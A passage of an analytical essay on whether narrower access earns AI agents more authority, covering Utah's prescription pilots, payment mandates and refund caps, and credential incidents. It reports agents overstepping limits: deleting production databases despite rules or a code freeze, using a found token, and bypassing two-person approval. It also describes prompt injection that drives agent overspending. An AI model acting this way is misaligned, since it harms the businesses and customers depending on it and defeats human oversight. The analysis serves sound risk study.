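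There is a related dispute over which patient records the agent can see. Surescripts records which drugs a patient has received, but a physician's files may also contain kidney tests, blood pressure readings, a new pregnancy or a note that a specialist stopped the drug. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, found no sign in public documents that the agent could see laboratory results or physicians' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote. If an agent asks patients about their recent tests, it depends on what they remember and choose to tell it.

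In its May memorandum, the Office considered requiring access to these records. It conceded that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot targets. It still recommended that Doctronic only encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and note the reasons of those who decline. A strict requirement would shut out many patients without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. Pharmacists and telehealth companies already renew some prescriptions without full records. The Office also argued that requiring records would add little safety because the drug list already excluded the medicines for which they would matter most.

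This last argument is a clear example of officials using the exchange, since they treat the narrow list as a reason to demand less of the agent. Its weakness is that the list includes drugs such as levothyroxine. The dispute also shows a limit of least privilege. Keeping the agent out of patients' records protects their privacy and reduces what an attacker could steal, but it also makes wrong renewals more likely. If agents earn authority by being safe, this one might earn more with wider permission to read and the same narrow permission to act.

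The memorandum proposed tighter rules for several risky drugs. Patients on blood thinners, for example, would answer screening questions about bleeding and see a physician regularly. It also called for Doctronic to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. The state later removed flecainide and butalbital, a barbiturate used for headaches.

### Who answers for a wrong renewal

The agreement protects Doctronic from the licensing division, but anyone harmed can still sue. Doctronic must compensate the state for any claims. The company's terms of service, however, stated that Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the cap would nearly always be $200. In its May memorandum, the Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewal decisions.

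State officials told the medical board that the changes to the pilot included updates to the terms. But an article published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* on August 31 still described terms that denied a physician–patient relationship, capped damages and required individual arbitration. The Office now bars companies in the sandbox from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, and requires them either to carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or to insure themselves.

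A draft law that the Office posted on November 24 would settle more of the questions about liability. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, anyone who controls a system that acts before a clinician reviews its output would count as a health care provider. That could include the developer and perhaps a hospital that configures the system. A patient could recover the full amount of damages from any one of them, and no sandbox agreement could waive malpractice liability.

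The draft also defines "meaningful review" strictly. A licensed provider must evaluate the specific output for the specific person before that person receives it, and must have the power to change it. Checking only a sample, checking afterwards, and approval by a clinician who has too many outputs to judge do not count. Phases two and three of the Doctronic pilot would not meet this definition. Systems without meaningful review could operate in Utah only under a temporary sandbox agreement. The agent's authority would then last only as long as the state kept renewing the agreement, however well the agent performed, unless the legislature changed the law again.

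### From renewals to first prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah expanded the program with three pilots, covering first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Nolla Health runs the acne pilot, August AI the refill pilot, and Expect Fitness the therapy pilot. Legion Health already had a refill pilot. Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026) reports that two of the state's large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on. Officials had earlier asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 further proposals.

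In the acne pilot, Nolla's system may diagnose acne and choose a treatment, although the state had defended Doctronic's pilot by saying that the AI could not initiate a prescription. Nolla's system is narrower than Doctronic's in other ways. It may prescribe only low-risk topical drugs, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid, and must turn away or escalate minors, severe cases and anyone pregnant or breastfeeding.

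The state also requires more checking of Nolla. Two independent physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage. To advance, the system needs at least 95% agreement with physicians and no missed exclusions across hundreds of cases. Physicians then check its prescriptions weekly after they are issued, and later sample at least 10% each month. A severe adverse event returns every case to full physician review. Doctronic's 91% agreement with the first reviewer would fall short of Nolla's 95% threshold, but the 97% from two reviewers would meet it, so the way the state counts agreement could decide whether a system gains authority. Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that new proposals must also pass a third-party evaluation, one of the changes that accompanied the October launch.

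Scope creep tends to undo narrow agents. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health law and a member of the state's advisory group, warned in *JAMA Health Forum* that vendors may change a system substantially after its adoption without the scrutiny it first received, as TechTarget reports. So far, Utah has added new agents, each with its own agreement and its own period of full review, but the drug list of the one agent with a published record, Doctronic's, has become shorter. Doctronic wants a longer list. Its other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that the company left out injectables for safety and hopes to add diabetes drugs and GLP-1s, a class that includes popular weight-loss injections, once the system has been shown to work. If the state added those drugs without starting them in phase one, the agent would renew them with authority granted on the basis of easier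 cases.

Utah's experience so far supports a limited version of the exchange of narrower access for greater authority. Because the list was closed, the state agreed to let an AI system attempt the job and planned for review to end. But review can end only after the agent also builds a record of agreement with physicians. The relative importance of scope and track record may differ in other phased grants of authority, including those for agents that handle money.

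### An eye test that needs no doctor

One medical AI system has had full authority over a single decision since 2018, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR to detect diabetic retinopathy. Digital Diagnostics now sells the system as LumineticsCore. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness if it isn't treated in time. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph both eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months, without a physician interpreting the images.

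The system shows how narrow a job can be when a regulator removes review entirely, although it is not an agent in the sense used here because it has no tools to act with. It answers one question, from one kind of image, about adults with diabetes not previously diagnosed with retinopathy. It cannot prescribe or treat. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary visit to a specialist. A missed case is more serious, but the disease usually progresses slowly and the patient should return for another test within a year.

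The system also had to pass a trial before it went on sale. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Staff with no experience of eye photography operated the camera after brief training. An independent reading center graded more detailed images of the same eyes, and the researchers compared the software's answers with those grades for the 819 participants who had complete results.

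The software had a *sensitivity* of 87.2%, meaning it detected that share of the people with more than mild retinopathy. Its *specificity*, the share of people without the condition whom it correctly cleared, was 90.7%. The researchers had set the thresholds in advance, at 85% and 82.5%. The software was given full authority even though it missed about 25 of the 198 participants with the condition. Several of the trial's authors had financial ties to the company, but the fixed thresholds and outside graders leave less room for those ties to affect the result than Doctronic's use of its own physicians does.

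Liability is clearer too. Digital Diagnostics accepts responsibility for the system's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance for them, so a clinic that buys the test does not have to answer for a diagnosis its staff did not make. The American Medical Association adopted a policy in 2019 that developers of autonomous medical AI should bear this liability because they are best placed to manage the risk.

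Even with this authority, clinics were slow to use the test. Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, searched about 11 billion billed procedures from January 2018 to June 2023 and found 15,097 claims under the billing code for autonomous retinopathy screening. That code dates only from 2021 and also covers competing products. The database does not contain every claim, clinics may run some tests without billing for them, and use may have grown since mid-2023. But roughly 38 million Americans have diabetes, and the count is tiny compared with the number who should have a yearly eye exam. It was still the second-highest for any AI procedure in the study, behind a heart scan analysis with 67,306 claims.

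Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, has paid about $45 for the test. At that rate, all 15,097 claims would come to less than $700,000. A clinic that tests 200 patients a year would take in about $9,000, which has to cover the camera, the software and the staff who take the photographs. In terms of the earlier calculation, the system's scope covers a small share of the work. An eye specialist's exam can also find glaucoma and cataracts, which the software does not look for, so a patient with a clear result may still need the appointment.

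## Agents that spend money up to a limit

Money is the easiest kind of authority to divide, because a company can set a cap at any figure and raise it in small steps. An enforced cap also limits the loss from one refund, whereas a closed list of drugs doesn't limit the harm from one wrong prescription renewal. Agents that handle money are therefore the most likely to gain authority in exchange for narrower access. They include customer-service agents, which return a company's money to its customers, and shopping agents, which spend the user's money.

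### Refund caps

Most public detail about refund caps comes from companies that sell or build the agents, so it describes recommended settings rather than what a particular retailer allows. In a post on Shopify's developer forum, *What guardrails are truly essential for safe autonomous refunds up to $200*, a developer building a support agent for online shops wanted "to make merchants comfortable removing manual approvals." The developer planned a hard limit of $200 or the value of the order, an automatic pause after a run of errors, and a receipt for every action. The limit would be in place first, and merchants would let the agent issue refunds without approval because of it. This was only a plan, based on a guess about what merchants would accept.

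SimbaVoice's *How AI Agents Handle Refunds and Returns*, a vendor's guide, suggests letting an agent refund up to $50 for ordinary returns and up to $100 for shipping problems that are clearly the company's fault. Anything larger goes to a person. The guide puts these limits in both the agent's instructions and the refund tool's code, which enforces them.

In the guide's sample code, however, only the $100 limit is fully enforced. The code allows a refund of between $50 and $100 if the reason is a shipping issue, and the agent supplies the reason. A customer can therefore raise the limit to $100 by persuading the agent that the courier was at fault. To enforce the $50 limit as well, the code itself would have to check the delivery record.

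A cap on payments also doesn't limit what an agent promises. SimbaVoice's sample instructions tell the agent to make no commitments about larger refunds, but that is only a stated limit. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a law journal article, argues that a chatbot's promises should bind the company that uses it. It relies on the doctrine of apparent authority, under which a business is responsible for the actions of someone it has led customers to believe can act for it. Otherwise, the article argues, companies could replace staff with cheap, unreliable bots and leave customers to bear the cost. If courts agree, a company whose agent promises a $400 refund might owe $400 even though its payment system caps refunds at $50.

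Some refund agents have no dedicated refund tool that could enforce a cap. The translation company DeepL describes an agent that logs in to a company's account and billing systems through a browser, as an employee would, and calculates the refund there. The company can make the agent pause for a person's approval, but doesn't have to. Any enforced limit would have to come from the billing system or the login's permissions.

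### From the model's judgment to fixed rules

Salesforce has moved some decisions in Agentforce, its platform for building agents, from the model to fixed rules. According to Salesforce, the model made every decision in the earlier version, from interpreting a request to choosing an action, and identical requests could lead to different outcomes. In October 2025 the company introduced Agent Script, a language in which developers write steps that the agent has to follow. *Introducing Hybrid Reasoning with Agent Script* (Winkelmeyer, 2025) lists order refunds and loan applications among the tasks that need strict, predictable steps. For example, a script can make a service agent look up a customer's membership status and order history, and leave the model to interpret the request and word the reply.

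A script reduces how much the model decides, but it does not necessarily narrow the agent's access, because the agent's credential may still permit everything it did before. If a fixed rule determines who qualifies for a refund and how much they get, the model influences the outcome only through the facts it passes to the rule, such as whether the courier was at fault.

In *The “Intern” in the Machine*, Salesforce presents this as an exchange in which the script "is what allows the agent to be hired" and more control now will allow more autonomy later. Salesforce sells the scripting tool, so it has an interest in this argument. By its own account, the model in Agentforce had discretion first, and the fixed steps came later in response to inconsistent results. Companies already using Agentforce had therefore given the agent authority before the limits were added. The exchange would fit a company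 that refused to use the agent until it had a script, but the essay does not name one.

The essay also predicts that companies will loosen the script as agents prove reliable, as they would for an intern. Its only example of loosening is one of Salesforce's own service agents, which was told broadly to be helpful and began recommending competitors' software. Salesforce then told it never to mention another company's product, which made it useless to customers who wanted to connect Salesforce to tools they already owned. The company dropped that rule and told the agent instead to act in the customer's best interest while remembering that it represents Salesforce. It made the change because the rule had made the agent less useful, before the agent had built up any record of good behavior under it. The rule also concerned what the agent said, so the case is little help in predicting when a company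 would raise a refund cap.

### A purchase under a signed mandate

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is the most detailed public design for shopping agents. It is a set of rules that lets agents, shops and payment companies check each other's messages. Google announced it in September 2025. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that Google contributed it in April 2026 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for its work on replacing passwords. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* also announced version 0.2, which added purchases made while the user is absent.

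The protocol relies on *mandates*, digitally signed statements of what an agent may buy and how it may pay. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants a certain pair of shoes once the price falls below $100. The purchase would go like this:

1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates. The checkout mandate lists acceptable items and shops. The payment mandate sets a price range and can also restrict the payee, the card and the dates.
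2. The user reads the mandates on a screen that no language model controls, and signs them, for example with a fingerprint. Both contain a key belonging to the agent, so a thief who copies them can't use them. They should expire as soon as the task allows.
3. The user leaves. When the price drops, the shop signs a cart showing the shoes and the price. The agent then signs two "closed" mandates for exactly that cart.
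4. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet that holds the user's card details, compares the payment with the limits the user signed. If the payment fits, the provider issues a token that can pay for this cart.
5. The shop compares the cart with the checkout mandate, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to the cart. Then the payment goes through.

If the shoes cost $120, the fourth step fails and the agent receives an error instead of a token. The shop or the credential provider can also ask the user to return and approve the purchase personally.

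AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary software to carry out these checks, even at a company that uses a language model for other parts of the sale. The designers assume that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent, including the user's own, as a possible attacker. Because the software enforces the price limit, even an agent under an attacker's control couldn't pay $120 for the shoes.

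AP2 also exchanges narrower access for greater authority. Users who are present approve the final cart themselves, so the agent has no authority to buy. To let the agent buy while they are away, they must first sign limits on that authority. However, AP2 is a specification, so it only makes this exchange possible, and shoppers still have to accept it.

Other payment companies offer tokens with some of the same restrictions. The processor Stripe has a token for agents that works only with one seller, up to a set amount and until a set time. Mastercard says its Agent Pay service recognizes and authenticates agents so that banks and shops can apply their own controls. Limits on seller, amount and time don't specify the goods, so an agent with a $100 token for the right shop could still buy the wrong shoes for $90. AP2's checkout mandate can list the exact pair.

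### How small payments add up

A cap on each payment limits total spending only if there is also a limit on the number of payments. Under AP2's *Payment Mandate*, a user can let an agent reuse a mandate, for instance to restock supplies. The user chooses how often the agent may pay, including "on demand," and can also set a maximum number of payments or a total budget.

Suppose an office signs a mandate that is valid for 30 days and allows up to $100 per payment. Hidden instructions on a seller's web page then make the agent buy as much as it can. The most it can spend depends on the other limits:

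| Limits besides the $100 cap | Most the agent can spend in 30 days |
|---|---|
| On demand, with no maximum or budget | No limit |
| Once a day | $3,000 |
| On demand, at most 10 payments | $1,000 |
| Once a week | $500 |
| On demand, with a total budget of $400 | $400 |

With the first setting, an agent that bought something every ten minutes would spend $14,400 a day until somebody noticed or the card reached its own limit. AP2's documentation describes the worst case as "strictly bounded," which is true of one payment but not of a reusable mandate with this setting.

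Refund agents have the same problem. If a fraudster finds a story that always convinces an agent with a $50 cap, 200 claims overnight would cost the company $10,000. Fini, another vendor, recommends limiting how often each customer can receive a refund as well as the amount. That would stop one customer from making repeated claims, but not a fraudster with 200 accounts. A total limit of $500 a day would keep the loss to $500, though honest customers would have to wait for a person after the agent reached it.

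Repeated errors also change when a company should drop review. In the earlier calculation, review paid for itself when an error cost more than about $444. A single error by an agent that can lose only $50 at a time falls below that threshold, but if the same mistake typically happens nine times before anyone notices, it costs $450, and review is worth paying for.

Total limits are harder to enforce than caps on single payments, because the software has to track what the agent has already spent. FARIGATE's *What your agent platform must present*, the documentation for a product that checks agents' mandates, explains that the product records budget and frequency limits but does not yet enforce them. If a customer signed a $400 budget and relied on that check alone, the agent could still spend more than $400.

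Even a mandate meant for one purchase is not fully protected against a second. AP2 requires the shopping agent's own software not to sign another purchase while the first may still go through. Payment companies may reject such overlapping purchases, but AP2 does not require them to. The only mandatory part of this safeguard is therefore on the agent's side, even though AP2 treats the agent as a possible attacker.

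### Permitted purchases that are still bad

AP2's documentation also gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, close to the main stage and for no more than $1,000. Software can easily check the number of tickets and the price, but checking that the seats are close to the stage is harder because AP2 limits goods by listing product identifiers, which the user may not know before the sale opens. If the mandate leaves the seats open, an agent could pay $990 for two seats at the back of the hall and pass every check.

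The mandate itself may also be wrong, because the agent drafts it and can list the wrong product if it misunderstands the request. Only the user can catch the error at that point, and the user may sign without reading closely. Every later check compares the purchase with the mandate, so the wrong product will pass.

*Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) says in its standfirst that "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." In Holmström's terms, a cap removes the most expensive choices from the permitted set but doesn't improve the agent's choice among the rest. How much this matters depends on what the agent is buying. The agent has little to decide when it reorders the same printer paper, but nearly everything to decide when it books a holiday for four under $5,000.

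### Few shoppers let agents pay

By late 2026, agents still handled a tiny share of payments. Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, told investors in October that purchases by agents would remain "very small" relative to the company's business over the next four quarters (Hobart-Williams, 2026, *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*). Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in operation and expected to double that number in the coming months. It processed 281 billion transactions in its latest financial year but did not disclose how many came from agents.

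In July, Mastercard cited an estimate that agents were involved in 0.4% of online purchases worldwide and 0.2% of their value. The average purchase through an agent was therefore worth about half as much as the average online purchase. Mastercard and Visa are both investing in this market and have little reason to understate it. The estimate may include purchases that a person approved at checkout, so agents may have paid on their own authority even less often. In September, Visa's McInerney said that consumers were using AI to shop but not yet giving agents control of payment, according to PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026).

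The low uptake of agent payments is only weak evidence that enforceable limits are not enough to win agents more authority. AP2 has covered unattended purchases only since April, and shops and banks need time to adopt a new payment system. Shoppers may also see little benefit in skipping a final click.

Mastercard's chief digital officer, Pablo Fourez, argues in PYMNTS's *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time* (2026) that consumers will have to gain confidence by using agents before they let the agents pay. On this view, limits would still help by keeping early purchases small enough to risk, but consumers would allow larger ones because of the agent's record. Utah's prescription pilots combine scope and record in much the same way.

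Visa expects payments between businesses, particularly automatic invoice payments, to be among the first uses to become common. A company usually knows which suppliers it pays and roughly how much it owes them, so it can set tight limits that still let the agent do most of the work. In the earlier calculation, such work has a high *s*, the share of tasks within the agent's scope.

### Who pays for a wrong purchase

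*Can You Get Your Money Back If an AI Agent Makes a Financial Mistake?* (Bramwell, 2026) calls legal protection for people whose agents make mistakes "murky." Whether users can recover their money probably depends largely on whether the payment exceeded the limits they signed. If it did, the companies that should have rejected it are the obvious ones to ask for the money. If the agent made a permitted but bad purchase, the user's signature is evidence that the user authorized it. So although signed limits protect users from losses above the cap, they may make losses below it harder to recover.

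In a dispute over an AP2 purchase, the parties can combine the mandates and receipts to establish what the user signed and what the agent bought. AP2 does not determine who should pay, and leaves the rules for resolving the dispute to others. The shopping agent and the shop can supply the checkout mandate, which covers the goods, while payment companies have the payment mandate, which covers the money.

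Panelists discussed this gap in November at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized. AP2's designers acknowledge that an automatic way to retrieve the checkout mandate would be useful, but they have not yet specified one. If a customer complains that an agent bought the wrong shoes, the bank may be able to confirm that they cost less than $100, but it would have to ask the shop or the agent's provider which shoes the customer authorized, and either of them might have to pay for the mistake.

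## When the credential reaches further than the job

Under the payment protocol AP2, a token can pay for only one cart. Many other credentials work on every system they cover, for anyone who holds them, even if their creator intended them for one small task. In several incidents in 2025 and 2026, an AI agent with a narrow job could use a credential that gave access to much more than the job required.

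If the agents that caused these losses had truly narrow access, organizations would have little reason to give such agents authority. But if their access was wide all along, the losses show how easily people misjudge what an agent can reach.

### PocketOS and a token for web addresses

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to handle reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday, April 24, 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, which its customers depended on. The founder described the loss in a post (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*), and the hosting company, Railway, gave its own account (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

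The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of storage. It looked for a token that would allow the deletion, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and sent a single deletion request. According to Crane, this took nine seconds, and nobody had asked the agent to delete anything.

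Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses people use to reach a service. He writes that he would never have stored it if he had known it could also delete production data. Abdelwahab confirms that the token covered the whole account, the widest access Railway offers. Railway's system treated the request like one from any script with a valid token.

The two accounts differ on whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane writes that nobody can limit Railway's tokens by operation, environment or resource, so that every token is "effectively root," meaning that it gives complete control. Abdelwahab lists four levels of access, and his descriptions suggest what each would have allowed:

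| Level of access | What it reaches | Could it have deleted the live database? |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything in the account, in every workspace | Yes |
| Workspace token | One workspace | Yes, if the database was in that workspace |
| Project token | One project, or one environment within it | Not if limited to staging |
| OAuth, for outside apps | Whatever the user explicitly grants | Only if the user had granted it |

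Workspace and project tokens are limited in where they work, but apparently not in which actions they permit. PocketOS presumably needed its custom domains for the live service, so even a project token might have been able to delete the live database. Abdelwahab is right that Crane could have had a narrower token, but it probably could not have been the domains-only token Crane thought he had. Abdelwahab also concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required.

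This token was in a file that the agent could read, on a machine where the agent could also run commands, although nobody had given the agent the token. An agent's breadth therefore includes whatever it can reach with the credentials it can find, and a company that counts only the credentials it issued will underestimate that breadth.

Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, reports a similar case from Archit Lohokare, whose company, AppViewX, sells protection against such failures. Somebody told an agent to create a sample database for testing. The agent found a key to a remote server and filled the sample with real personal data, which anyone on the team could then see. Lohokare thinks over-permissioning is close to a default, because builders would rather grant broad access than have an agent stall later for lack of a permission.

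The PocketOS agent was working under stated limits. When Crane asked for an explanation, it quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" that the user had not requested, and wrote that it had violated the principles it was given. Git tracks versions of code, so the rule, read literally, did not cover deleting storage at Railway. The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of why it acted, but a token without permission to delete would have stopped the agent regardless of what it guessed or how it read the rule.

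Crane wrote his post more than 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway's ordinary backups were in the same volume as the database, so PocketOS had lost access to both. It restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from companies that no longer had records of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

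Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026). The lasting loss was much smaller than Crane had feared, but his customers still had a weekend of emergency work. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps off-site copies in case of disaster, whether or not a customer has set up backups.

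Railway's main remedy was a delay. Deletions made in its dashboard already took effect only after 48 hours, during which the customer could undo them, but deletion requests sent by software took effect immediately. Railway extended the delay to those requests and to the deletion of backups. Crane had asked for a stricter remedy, a review step that an agent could not complete by itself, such as a confirmation sent by text message. With a delay, the agent doesn't have to wait for anybody, and a person needs to act only when something has gone wrong. In terms of the earlier calculation, the delay lowers *H*, the cost of an error, without adding *c*, the cost of a review, to every action.

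Railway also promised to make the scope of each token clearer, and it recommends that agents connect through its own server for AI tools. Users of the server choose which projects the agent can reach, and the tokens are short-lived and never stored in a file. Abdelwahab writes that the server's fixed set of tools makes it "not possible for an agent to go rogue." This claim is too strong, because an agent that can read a user's files may still find an old account token and use it to bypass the server. To prevent this, a company has to withdraw the old credentials as well as issue better ones.

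### Salesloft Drift and the chat window

The Drift breach of August 2025 did not require a mistake by an AI model. Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams, had acquired it the year before, according to The Record. Companies could connect Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records, and Drift then held a token for each company's Salesforce account.

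Thieves got into Salesloft's systems and took these tokens. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported for Google, in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, that the thieves used them from about August 8 to August 18 to copy large amounts of data from Salesforce accounts. Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 organizations that might be affected.

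The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare used the Drift chatbot to let visitors to its website contact the company. Cloudflare (2025) reported that the thieves used its Drift token to list the kinds of records in its Salesforce account and to count the accounts, contacts and users there. They then copied the text of Cloudflare's customer support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare learned of the theft six days later, when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it.

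A chat agent may need to record a new contact or look up an existing one, but it probably doesn't need to read every support case. Cloudflare later advised other organizations to check that outside applications have only the access their function requires.

Although the thieves took only text, some of it gave access to other systems. Larsen and colleagues concluded that the thieves were mainly looking for credentials, such as passwords and keys to cloud services. Cloudflare searched its stolen data and found 104 tokens for its services, which customers could have pasted into support requests. It replaced all of them and found no suspicious use. Permission to read text can therefore give someone the means to act, if the text contains a password. The read-only agents that Pan and colleagues described may have been able to do more than their permissions suggested.

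SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) argues that most customers probably saw Drift as just another approved application. Connecting it made the security of their Salesforce data depend on the security of Salesloft's cloud systems. SpecterOps sells software that maps such dependencies, but Cloudflare's account supports the point. The thieves used the agent's credential without using the agent, so Cloudflare could not have learned of this risk from a year of flawless conversations with website visitors. An agent's reliability, the usual reason for trusting it when its access is not narrow, does not protect against this kind of theft.

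Narrower limits did protect some of Drift's customers. Okta, which sells login and identity software, had set its Salesforce account to accept Drift's token only from approved network addresses. Thieves tried to use the stolen token from elsewhere and failed, according to Okta's *The Salesloft incident*. Okta has an interest in advertising its precautions, but its case is unusually comparable to Cloudflare's because both companies used the same product and were targeted by the same thieves. Okta's limit restricted where the token worked but not what it could read, so it would have given less protection against someone working from an approved address.

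The thieves also took tokens for Drift's email connection. Larsen and colleagues found that, even after the theft, these tokens could open only the email accounts that someone had connected to Drift, and no others at the same company. The thieves used them to enter a very small number of accounts.

CyberScoop, which interviewed Okta's security chief, David Bradbury, about the blocked attempts, explained that many companies do without address restrictions because setting them up is manual, often laborious, and requires help from every vendor in the chain. In the earlier calculation, this is the effort of maintaining the boundary. A company has to do this work continually but benefits only if somebody steals the token.

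After the theft, the companies involved first cut access. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens on August 20, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. Salesloft later took Drift offline. Cloudflare removed all of Salesloft's software, disconnected every outside application from its Salesforce account, and reconnected them one at a time with new credentials and stricter controls. It now replaces those credentials weekly. These steps could not recover the stolen support cases, so Cloudflare could only invalidate the credentials in them and warn the affected customers.

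### Binance and its internal AI tool

On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* (Roberts, 2026) attributes the theft to North Koreans and calls it the biggest hack in cryptocurrency history. After its own investigation, Binance described an operation that involved several steps over months. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) lists a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's internal AI tools among the steps.

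Press reports differ in how much weight they give the AI tool. Landymore (2026) makes it central in his headline, *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*. "Vibe coding" means building software by describing it to an AI system in plain language. A cyber expert interviewed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* said that Binance's own AI tools became part of the hack, which also exposed the risk of fake job interviews.

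According to Binance, the thieves used several things for their own ends, including the AI tool and an employee's computer (Betz, 2026, *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto heist*).

How much this case matters for trading access for authority depends on where the tool's permissions came from. If the tool had its own credentials for sensitive systems, it resembled Drift, and narrower credentials might have stopped the thieves or slowed them down. If it used the permissions of whichever engineer was running it, narrowing the tool's access alone would have achieved little, because thieves who control an engineer's computer can already do much of what the engineer can, with or without an AI tool.

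Binance's remedies fit the second possibility slightly better. The company rebuilt systems and withdrew credentials connected with the affected engineers (Cabral, 2026, *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist*). But any company would probably replace its engineers' credentials after such a theft, whatever the AI tool could reach. Binance also said it would invest more in AI-enabled detection and was working on a fund for security research, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*. Detection may catch a theft sooner, but it doesn't change an agent's permissions.

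Binance's co-chief executive, Richard Teng, said in early November that the company had replenished 98% of the affected assets, according to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool to Steal* (2026). If that is a share of the full $6.34 billion, about $127 million had not been replenished. The figure does not show how much Binance recovered from the thieves, because a company can replenish assets with its own money.

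### Opposite remedies at Replit and Amazon

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two incidents from 2025 that led to different kinds of remedy. In July, a coding agent from Replit, a company that lets people build software by describing it, deleted a customer's production database. The agent reported that it had done so during a "code and action freeze," when it was supposed to change nothing.

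The freeze was an instruction that the agent could ignore. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing an enforced limit, an automatic separation between the development database and the live one. An agent that ignores a freeze while developing an app should then be able to damage only test data. The agent has less access but is as free as before within the development database. Of all the remedies, this one comes closest to trading narrower access for greater authority, because a customer could now reasonably let the agent make changes there without checking each one.

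In December, engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, were using the company's coding agent, Kiro. According to Wang and colleagues, somebody assigned it to fix a bug, and it inherited an engineer's elevated access. It bypassed the two-person approval required for changes to live systems and took an AWS service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

Amazon replied that misconfigured access was at fault, not AI. The company sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to prefer this explanation. The explanation also doesn't fully clear the agent, since an outage like this requires both excessive access and a decision to use it. The PocketOS token had likewise been harmless until an agent decided to delete a volume. But if the access was wrong, Amazon could have prevented the outage by correcting it, without improving the agent's judgment. This is the main argument for enforced limits.

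Amazon's announced safeguards included mandatory review by a colleague before anyone gets access to production systems, whereas Replit had narrowed what its agent could reach. One reason for the difference may be that the two agents had different jobs. An agent that develops a new app can do nearly all its work on test data, while one that repairs a running service eventually has to change that service. With a boundary around test data, the share of work that fits inside it, *s*, is high for the first job and low for the second.

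### Why nobody can calculate a failure rate

We cannot tell from the published counts how often agents go beyond their jobs, or whether those with narrow access do less damage.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection of users' complaints. It draws on 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities, several of them about coding tools. A language model identified 4,367 posts in which an agent had departed from what its user expected, and extracted 6,623 passages that each described one failure. In 7.5% of these passages, the agent had widened the task without approval. In 4.2%, it had taken a consequential or hard-to-reverse action without asking, and in 1.3% it had bypassed a safety or security control. The opposite complaint, that an agent kept asking for permission when it should have carried on, appeared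 in 1.2%.

These percentages are shares of complaints. They do not mean that agents widen 7.5% of their tasks, because nobody knows how many tasks the users gave their agents or how many failures went unreported. Each complaint also counts equally, whether the agent edited one extra file or deleted a database.

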